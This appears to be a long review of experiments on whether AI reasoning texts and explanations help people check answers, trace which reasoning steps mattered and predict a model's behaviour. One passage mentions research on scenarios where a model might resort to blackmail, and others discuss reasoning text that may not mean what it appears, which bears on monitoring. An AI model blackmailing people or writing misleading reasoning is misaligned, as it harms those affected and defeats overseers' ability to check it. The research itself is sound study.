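After each judgement, people said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. People said yes most often for the one-sided arguments even though these came from a model that had not produced the answers or seen R1's reasoning, and so could not have been accounts of how R1 reached its answers.

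When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing explanations make people worse at catching errors. But people rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, so some may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. The percentages also imply that answers with "unhelpful" reasoning were wrong somewhat more often, about 56% of the time, against about 45% for those with "helpful" reasoning.

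*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a related mismatch. In the experiment, 50 people saw the same solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms about correct reasoning.

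### Summaries and full reasoning text

Summaries are easier to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had one group of 25 people rate R1's reasoning text and another rate summaries of it, on questions about the timing of events. On a 5-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 4.55 with summaries and 3.46 with the full text. They rated the mental demand at 2.87 with summaries and 4.65 with the full text. They did not have to judge whether any answer was correct. On the exam questions, where people did have to judge correctness, the summary group scored 3 points lower than the full-text group, far too small a difference to count against summaries.

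A much larger experiment suggests that the length of a model's reasoning makes little difference to how often people agree with it. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted hiring decisions with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the second half, they also saw a score for each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it. People agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, but only 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

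Here the reasoning was clearly harmful because people, unlike the exam readers, had information that should have made them overrule the AI more often. Shortening the reasoning did not remove the harm, but the brief version contained only the first of the extensive version's three lines of reasoning. A summary that pointed out the weakest step might work differently.

### Two-sided arguments in other experiments

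The idea of showing both sides goes back at least to a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. Showing people arguments for and against a claim, instead of ChatGPT's single explanation, raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when that explanation was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the explanation was right.

People mostly chose whichever side sounded stronger, which works badly when a model can argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The argument against it correctly put him fifth, but some readers believed the argument for it, which only repeated that he was third. In 26.9% of cases, people relied on both arguments reaching the same conclusion, which happened when ChatGPT failed to argue for its assigned side. This clue was useful, but a model that is more capable or follows instructions more closely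 might not provide it.

These readers, like the people who saw only Wikipedia passages, had no verdict from ChatGPT to follow, which may explain some of the improvement. The exam experiment is a better test in this respect because the two-sided group did see R1's answer.

Other researchers have let the two sides answer each other. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, sometimes after questioning two AI advisers on opposite sides and sometimes after questioning one, which argued for the wrong side half the time. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two advisers and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. People who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser argued against it. The advisers had sources to cite, and each claim took about 11 minutes, so the setup was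 very different from showing a paragraph of pros and cons under an answer.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific and technical topics and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with one adviser. The rise after a debate was significant, but that group started lower. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could be due to chance because the groups were small (about 92 and 80 people, judging by the percentages). Carro and colleagues describe earlier results on debate as mixed, with clearer benefits in experiments where the debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

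One-sided explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right on six out of ten. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted 62.5% of right answers and replaced 27.5% of wrong ones with the correct answer. When they also saw an explanation from ChatGPT-5, they accepted 89.2% of right answers and corrected 47.5% of wrong ones. On visual puzzles, with explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers.

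Each group had just 20 people, but the improvement on the logic questions is large. It also counts against Fok and Weld's view that people can't use written rationales for logic questions to verify an answer. A logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it, so perhaps a clear enough argument makes checking the answer easier than solving the question from scratch.

### When arguing both sides is worth the cost

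Two-sided arguments make people reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Whether they help overall depends on how often the model is right and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people accept answers at the rates in the exam experiment. Over 1,000 answers, replacing one-sided arguments with two-sided ones would lead people to accept about 11 fewer wrong answers but reject about 57 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is more than five times as bad as rejecting a right one. This threshold is six with the figures from Si and colleagues, and about nine with the exam figures if two-sided arguments replace full reasoning text instead.

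If the model is right only half the time, two-sided arguments do better than one-sided ones in both experiments, even when the two mistakes are equally bad. They do about as well as reasoning text. These estimates assume that people would accept answers from a better model at the same rates, but they might learn to trust it more.

A ratio of five or nine could easily be reasonable for a wrong drug dose, but not for a wrong quiz answer. But a person can also look up a dose, and in the fact-checking experiment, people who read Wikipedia passages did about as well as people who read arguments for both sides. Two-sided arguments therefore make most sense for problems like the exam questions, where mistakes are serious and there is no source to consult.

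## Whether readers can tell which reasoning steps mattered

The exam readers accepted more right answers when they saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text, but they only had to judge whether its answers were correct. Someone who reads the text to learn how the model works needs to know which earlier sentences led the model to write a later one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify those sentences.

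### Deleting one sentence at a time

A language model takes in everything written so far before it adds the next word, so researchers can alter the earlier text and watch what changes. Levy and colleagues choose a target sentence in the reasoning text, delete one earlier sentence, keep all the others, and let the model write the target again. They set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its likeliest next word, so any change must come from the deletion. In plain notation:

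Sentence c influences sentence t if M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, and M is the next sentence the model writes. The deleted sentence can't be the one directly before the target, because the model would write it again. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted a score of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the scores in between.

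They applied this to reasoning texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school-level word problems that both models solved, and built 50 questions from the results. Each question shows the text up to the target and marks four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changes the target when deleted. As a hint, it also shows how the rewritten target begins. Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, giving 4,000 responses, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

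In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that influences it is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model writes "So first, maybe I should find ..." instead. One of the marked sentences restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and deleting it makes no difference, even though it looks like the obvious source.

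### What readers chose

People picked the influential sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best of the 80 participants scored 48%. Scientific background, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference.

Scores differed widely between the models, averaging 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen-3's. Eighty people guessing at random would almost never average as low as 20.9%, so something in Qwen-3's texts was drawing readers to the wrong sentences. It is less certain that it's generally harder to tell which steps mattered in Qwen-3's texts, because each model supplied only about 25 questions and the statistical test allowed for differences between people but not between questions.

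On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence. According to the results section, that choice was right on 40% of the 25, or 10 questions. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Choosing at random would get 10 or more right about 7% of the time, so even the choices readers agreed on were not clearly better than chance.

### Sentences with a backup

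Deleting a sentence shows only whether the model needs it. If two sentences carry the same information, deleting either one may change nothing, so the test counts neither as an influence. This probably explains part of the sprint example, since the 60 metres also appear in the problem, which remains in the model's input.

In a problem about sheep, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and in the target sentence Qwen-3 multiplies 4 by 20. Most readers chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many. The calculation does use that premise, but Qwen-3 repeats it just before the target, so deleting the first copy has no effect and the choice counts as wrong. Looking for duplicates would not have reliably helped a careful reader, because the correct choice, "Seattle has 20 sheep", also repeats something from an earlier sentence, and deleting it did change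 the target.

The test also misses indirect influence. If one reasoning step is that 4 students take contemporary dance and the next is that 16 remain, deleting the first step still leaves the 16 available for later steps.

An obvious remedy for redundancy is to delete sentences in pairs. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried this on texts from four small reasoning models. They ranked earlier sentences by influence, then scored each ranking by how much less likely the later text became when they removed the top sentences. On school-level problems, adding paired deletions improved the scores by less than 1%. This is weak evidence against redundancy. They picked the pairs at random, so few would have contained a sentence and its backup. Their statistical model also added up the effects of single sentences, so it could not represent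 two sentences that substitute for each other.

Redundancy therefore makes some of the readers' errors look reasonable, though nobody has counted how many. It doesn't explain why a filler phrase would matter.

### A different sentence, the same conclusion

Levy and colleagues regenerate only one sentence after a deletion and do not follow the reasoning to the final answer. In one dance-class question, the target sentence is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the deletion, the model begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25...", which is another way to do the same calculation. In a problem about discounted glasses, DeepSeek-R1 works out the total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" When its opening words, "Okay, let's see.", are deleted, it skips this self-check and states the total. The test does not show whether this change would have affected the final answer.

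Sometimes the model restores the content of a sentence that researchers removed. In a question about an interrupted download, the target sentence is a query about whether the restart wipes out the progress so far, and the sentence that influenced it is "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Without that sentence, Qwen-3 writes "Let me break it down step by step" where the target used to be, and the target might have followed a sentence or two later. Most readers chose the sentence describing the restart, a sensible guess about what prompted the query, even though the hint nearly gave away the right choice.

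*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by regenerating the text repeatedly until the removed idea no longer reappears. In scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the sprint example is not unusual. The researchers took 10 hard mathematics problems and restarted a smaller DeepSeek model's reasoning 100 times from each sentence. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation. But when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect, so which sentences matter most depends on how their effect is measured. "Let me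 break this down" is a plan of sorts, although James's sprint problem is so easy that the model would presumably answer 540 metres without it.

### Logical support and causal influence

People may be much better at identifying which sentences logically support the target than which ones caused it. Levy and colleagues did not ask about logical support, so their scores can't show whether readers misunderstood the argument.

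*ReasoningFlow* offers some evidence that people can agree on how reasoning steps relate even when those relations don't match the steps' causal effects. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators independently mark how the sentences in 31 reasoning texts relate to one another, such as whether one follows from or corrects another. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared links of this kind with causal effects, which they measured by hiding one sentence at a time from the model. The causal effects predicted the links no better than choosing the nearest sentences did. The annotators were the researchers, using their own detailed scheme, so ordinary readers would probably agree less. The causal measure may also be noisy when sentences are far apart. A cleaner test would ask the same readers, about the same texts, both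 how the sentences relate and which ones mattered.

Language models are also poor at finding influential sentences by reading. Wei and colleagues asked models to rank sentences by influence, and in some cases the model had written the text itself. One model's own best ranking scored 107, while a ranking made by deleting sentences one at a time scored 231. Deletion has an advantage because the scoring also works by deletion, but the gap is very large.

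### What the text reveals about the model

In a follow-up, *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) propose that reasoning text is best seen as stored working material. They imagine a person whose memory resets every ten seconds solving a problem on a whiteboard, able to add only one word between resets. The notes would be essential, but they would leave out most of the thinking, and an onlooker could misread them.

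They give the example of a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It could add 10 to each number before writing it down, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 before using it. The program would still work, but someone reading the written numbers would get every value wrong. This shows that text can be useful to a system without meaning what it appears to mean, but it is not evidence that reasoning models write text this way.

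On simple tasks, a model's answer seems to depend on its written steps roughly as the text suggests. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B chains of lookups involving invented words. At one written step, they replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had produced a different word. In 76.9% of cases, the final answer changed to the one they had predicted. When they edited the word in the text instead, this happened in 88.2% of cases, so tests that only edit text may overstate how much the written steps matter. For the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate when replacing internal activity fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

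The result from Levy and colleagues means that readers will often be wrong about which sentence in a model's reasoning led to a later one, at least when the later one is the next sentence, and that they need an experiment to find out. It doesn't mean that the reasoning text has no effect. Outsiders can't easily run such an experiment on the leading commercial models, because many of them show only a summary of their reasoning, and deleting a sentence from a summary wouldn't show what the model used.

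No one appears to have repeated the human test with newer models. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) cites the original test as one reason to treat reasoning text as further behaviour to analyse rather than as a probe of the mechanism.

### Useful to models, hard for people

The reasoning texts that work best for training models are not always the easiest for people to follow. Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text. R1's full text produced the most accurate results for three of the four models, although readers found it much more demanding than summaries. Step-by-step solutions generated by an ordinary algorithm were among the least useful for training, but people rated them the most interpretable. These solutions scored 4.86 out of 5 for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion, even though no language model had written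 them.

Models can have trouble with each other's reasoning too. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models about 84,000 partial reasoning texts from 12 stronger models and recorded how often the weaker models reached the right answer. Texts from more accurate models tended to help less, but the correlation was only −0.39, and the most helpful texts came from Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models.

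AI judges have rated reasoning as far more readable than people have. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), an AI judge gave R1 and three other models legibility scores above 99%. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated R1's text the lowest of any kind for how easily they could follow each step. The two studies used different texts and scales, but an AI judge is evidently a poor substitute for human readers.

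Models can write more readable reasoning without losing accuracy. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had models divide their work into self-contained steps, each with its goal, premises and result. Readers could click on a step to see what it relied on, or correct it and have the model continue from there. Accuracy on mathematics problems did not fall, and people rated the format more useful and easier to use.

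### Using the text to check an answer

Regardless of the deletion test's results, a reader can still use reasoning text to check an answer without knowing what caused each sentence, as with the perimeter of the right triangle.

Lee and colleagues found some features of reasoning text that could help readers tell which steps mattered. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, steps were correct 78% of the time when followed by approving comments from the model, 66% when followed by uncertain comments and 46% when followed by negative ones. A remark such as "but I am not sure" is therefore a good place to start looking for mistakes.

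A reader who finds a mistake has to check whether the answer depends on it before rejecting the answer. About 80% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning, and only 14% contributed to a wrong answer. Language models did most of the labelling behind these figures. Lee and colleagues did not test whether ordinary readers could trace these connections in a text several hundred steps long.

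## Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

An explanation may let readers predict how a model will answer a similar question, even if they can't tell which step of the model's reasoning led to the next. For example, a model asked whether a tomato plant would survive a night outdoors at −5 °C might answer no and explain that frost kills tomato plants. A reader would predict from this explanation that the model will also answer no for −1 °C. If the model answers yes, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, regardless of whether the plant would survive.

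Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets readers predict the model's next answer. Researchers score a prediction by whether it matches the model's actual answer, even if that answer is wrong.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply this test to free-form explanations from language models. In one of their examples, a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can. If it also answers that penguins can fly, its explanation is false but a good guide to its behaviour. They proposed two measures:

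Precision = follow-up questions where the model gives the answer its explanation implies ÷ follow-up questions where the explanation implies an answer

Generality = 1 − average similarity between the follow-up questions where the explanation implies an answer

If an explanation implies answers to six follow-up questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. Its generality is higher when the questions are more varied. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" implies answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

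The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain their answers to yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said the opposite. Language models wrote follow-up questions like this one, and crowd workers judged which answer, if any, each explanation implied. Precision, the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers, was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4.

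Those figures are hard to interpret because nobody made predictions without an explanation. A reader who knows the facts could predict many of GPT-4's answers without one. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not given, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the crowd workers were using the explanations, but the drop doesn't show how much the ordinary explanations helped.

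Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (about 0.02), although people agreed moderately with each other about plausibility (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to help them predict its answers.

### Predictions by 28 people

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. In the first phase, 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, saw a yes/no question with GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a variant of the question and rated their confidence. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

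| How the variant differed from the original question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced the key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changed a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Changed a condition ("If …") | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
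| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |

Each row covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions, and the overall gain is about 14 in 700. Hong and Roth write that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy, which is too strong for a gain this small and uneven. They report no significance test for the gain.

The first three kinds of variant were easier partly because small edits often leave a model's answer unchanged, so a reader can do fairly well by predicting the same answer again. Variants that changed the conditions were much harder. In one case, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace bowling pins, because they differ in shape and weight and are meant to honour acting. In the variant, someone had modified the Oscars to match a pin's size, shape and weight. A reader can't tell from the explanation whether GPT-4 would still answer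 no. People did worse than random guessing on variants like this, even with the explanation.

Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the variant. But a persuasive detail could mislead people. One person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Participants always saw the explanation in the second phase, so some of their extra confidence may have come from seeing the questions again. At one point, the instructions also wrongly described the explanation as the model's reasoning for the follow-up question rather than the original one, which gave anyone who believed it good reason to feel confident. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models. Even so, the gap between confidence and accuracy resembles the earlier finding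 that longer explanations made readers surer without making them better at judging answers.

### Models standing in for readers

Having people make these predictions is slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models instead. Hong and Roth used both. With explanations, GPT-4.1's accuracy at predicting GPT-4's answers rose by about 17 percentage points, averaged over the seven kinds of variant, compared with 2 points for people.

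Much of that difference comes from the scoring. GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to guess. Explanations made GPT-4.1 decline less often. If it had tossed a coin each time it declined, its accuracy would have risen by about 9 points. This is a rough estimate, since some of the published figures can't be right. (In one row, the judge makes more correct guesses than guesses.)

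On the questions that both people and a model judge answered, GPT-3.5 made the same prediction as people about 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, averaged about 57%, so it was no closer to people.

Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.486 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.504 among people. But their crowd workers had passed a qualifying test and only had to decide what an explanation implied, while the students had to guess even when the explanation implied nothing. Nobody reported how often the students agreed with each other, so 60% might be close to the most any judge could reach.

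The average benefit of explanations was several times larger for the model judge than for people, so their disagreements on single questions did not cancel out. Model judges are therefore useful for finding effects worth testing on people, but they are a poor guide to the size of those effects.

### Explanations from another model

With that caution, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has the best evidence on newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The variants were mostly real records, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two features. Five language models made the predictions, and explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The researchers also report the share of wrong predictions that explanations corrected:

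Share corrected = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The earlier figure of roughly a third for the best models uses this measure, and the lowest result was 11%. The same formula gives about 5% for the 28 students, though they were predicting an older model's answers on a different task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also tested whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, their own explanations corrected 35.9% of wrong predictions and the borrowed ones 31.7%. Across the five families, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the benefit. The remaining benefit suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its own behavior that other models' explanations lack.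 But most of the benefit apparently comes from a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

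Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar pattern with three small models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 raised a judge's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama 3's answers and by about 18 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Part of this gain may have little to do with understanding the model, because in the successful example they print, the reasoning already contains the answer to the follow-up question.

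They also found that using a fixed template to name the sentence in the passage that had most influenced the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

### Explanations from the wrong week

If the mere presence of an explanation makes readers confident, an explanation of a different case should make them almost as confident. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models made all 2,730 judgements.

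The same two models had also written the explanations, which covered a separate program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, not the models' own answers. The judges saw each forecast, the data behind it and how much each input had raised or lowered it, and then estimated how far off the forecast was. Some also read an explanation of that forecast, and others read one written for a different week.

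| What the judge read | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Explanation of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Explanation of another week's forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content, but the evidence for this is weak. The wrong week's explanation raised confidence by 0.09 points, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In three of their other experiments, explanations did not significantly raise confidence.

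The flat accuracy is even less informative. The judges chose between four ranges of error, and 29 of the 60 forecasts fell in the same range. A judge that always picked that range would have scored 48.3%, more than any group in the table. If judges couldn't do the task with the full data, there was little reason to expect prose about the data to help.

In another experiment, closer to the tomato question, the researchers changed three of the forecasting program's inputs and asked judges whether its forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same. Judges were right 53.3% of the time without an explanation and 57.9% with one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

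The clearest result came when the researchers fed the program false figures for past consumption, which made its forecasts unreliable. Judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and 15% with one. They called 95% of the sound forecasts reliable without an explanation and 98% with one. So explanations made the judges accept more forecasts of both kinds and made them worse at telling the two apart. Repeating the test with people, and with explanations from the wrong week, could show whether any fluent text has the same effect.

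### Empty reasons

The idea of using an empty reason as a control comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is empty because everyone at a copier has to make copies.

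When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 93% if given the empty reason and 94% if given the real one. When it was large, 24%, 24% and 42% agreed. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without considering its content, unless agreeing takes some effort.

The experiment is much better known than its evidence justifies. The statistician Andrew Gelman notes in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that each small-favour group had only about 15 people. The jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. In Folkes's later copier experiments, reported in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people agreed less often when the reason was "I don't want to wait" than when it was "I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Folkes did not reproduce the original result,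 though the wording was not identical.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. The participants thought they were learning from an AI. After each attempt, one group saw only the right answer, a second also saw a useful explanation, and a third saw the answer with an empty explanation. Then everyone took a test without help.

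People rated useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. On the test, people who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones. People who had read empty explanations did no better than those who had read none. Compared with people who had read no explanation, those who had read useful ones earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy, but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.07).

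This is good evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of comprehension. But the researchers wrote the explanations, and the answers were always right, so the experiment can't show whether an empty explanation from a language model would lead people to accept a wrong answer. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) used answers from language models and found that people tended to trust them whatever type of explanation they came with. But when people could rank several responses, false explanations lowered their trust. Neither study asked people to predict what a model would do next. A direct test would show people a model's real explanation, one that only restates its answer, or no explanation, and then ask them to predict the model's answer to a variant of the question.

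## The same reasoning shown as prose, pseudo-code and a graph

Most of the explanations discussed so far were prose, and readers often missed the mistakes in them. The same reasoning might be easier to check in a format that shows how its steps connect. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026). They had 125 undergraduates at two American universities check solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats.

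### One solution in four formats

One of the problems describes a bathroom with 10 six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length, and asks for its area in square feet. The right answer is 50. The invented solution below gets 60, because it divides by 10 instead of 12 when it converts the length to feet. In plain text, it reads:

> The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. In feet, the width is 60 ÷ 12 = 5. The length is 120 ÷ 10 = 12. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

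The interactive text shows the same steps one at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. A panel on the left shows the question and a summary of its numbers, and each quantity has its own colour throughout.

Pseudo-code looks like a program, but its purpose is to be easy for people to read. It puts each step on its own line:

```
width_in  = 10 * 6                 # 60
length_in = 20 * 6                 # 120
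width_ft  = width_in / 12          # 5
length_ft = length_in / 10         # 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft   # 60
```

A separate panel listed the value of each variable as readers stepped through the lines. Readers could replay the steps but couldn't run the code with other numbers.

The graph has boxes for the quantities and arrows for the operations, with some text underneath:

```
[10 tiles] --× 6--> [60 in]  --÷ 12--> [5 ft]  --\

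×--> [60 sq ft]
[20 tiles] --× 6--> [120 in] --÷ 10--> [12 ft] --/
```

Here the two conversions to feet are one above the other, so the 10 looks out of place. The paragraph contains the same numbers, but the reader has to line them up mentally.

### What the students found

Each student checked ten solutions in a single format, with no time limit. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to say which step was faulty. Nine of the ten contained a planted mistake, each of a different kind, such as a calculation error, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

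| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Zhou and colleagues report that all three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The three did not differ significantly from one another in judging solutions, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

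The printed statistics contain some errors. The overall test of whether the four formats differ has the same result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, locating the faulty step and time taken. Three different sets of measurements would almost never give identical results, so at least two of the results are probably copying mistakes. One follow-up statistic (U = 300.8) is impossible, because U is always a whole number or ends in .5.

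The advantage of interactive text in judging solutions is also doubtful. Its reported p-value is 0.047 after correction for multiple comparisons, but a rough recalculation from the reported U statistic, assuming about 31 people per group, gives 0.03 before correction and 0.08 after. The graph's advantage over plain text remains clearly significant under the same check.

### Colours and panels, or code and graphs?

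The experiment can't show that code or graphs themselves helped, because plain text lacked the two panels, summary, colours and step buttons that the other formats had. The closest thing to a control is interactive text, which is prose with these features added. Its readers scored 7 points higher than readers of plain text at judging solutions, and readers of the graph scored 12 points higher. For locating the faulty step, the gains were 13 and 19 points. More than half of the graph's advantage appeared without a graph, and the rest could be due to chance. A better test would give plain text the same panels, summary and colours.

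The students rated the graph highest for understanding the solution and finding mistakes, the pseudo-code highest for engagement, and the interactive text highest as a way to study maths in future, so their ratings don't show a single best format either.

### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups did, so a format could raise scores just by making people more suspicious. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions. They explain that a balanced test covering all nine kinds of mistake would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire people.

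The published scores limit how many wrong solutions each group could have caught. The graph group's lead over the plain-text group is smallest if everyone who saw the graph accepted the one right solution and everyone who saw plain text rejected it. Even then, the graph group would have rejected 84% of the wrong solutions and the plain-text group 82%, so the graph group must have caught more. The same calculation doesn't settle the question for the other two formats.

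Locating the faulty step is better evidence that people found the mistake than judging the solution is, because people can reject a solution out of suspicion without knowing which step is wrong. The large gains in locating errors suggest that people with the interactive formats were finding mistakes. It is unclear whether the percentages cover all the wrong solutions or only those that people rejected.

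The experiment can't show how often each format would lead people to reject correct work, because each student saw only one correct solution, which gave only about 31 such judgements per format. Current models get most school maths problems right, so a format that makes people look for mistakes could do more harm than good.

The results by kind of mistake have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any of the nine kinds, which they take as a sign that the benefit is general. But each student saw each kind only once, so there were only about 31 judgements per format for each kind. A test with so few would probably miss even a difference as large as the overall 12-point gap between the graph and plain text.

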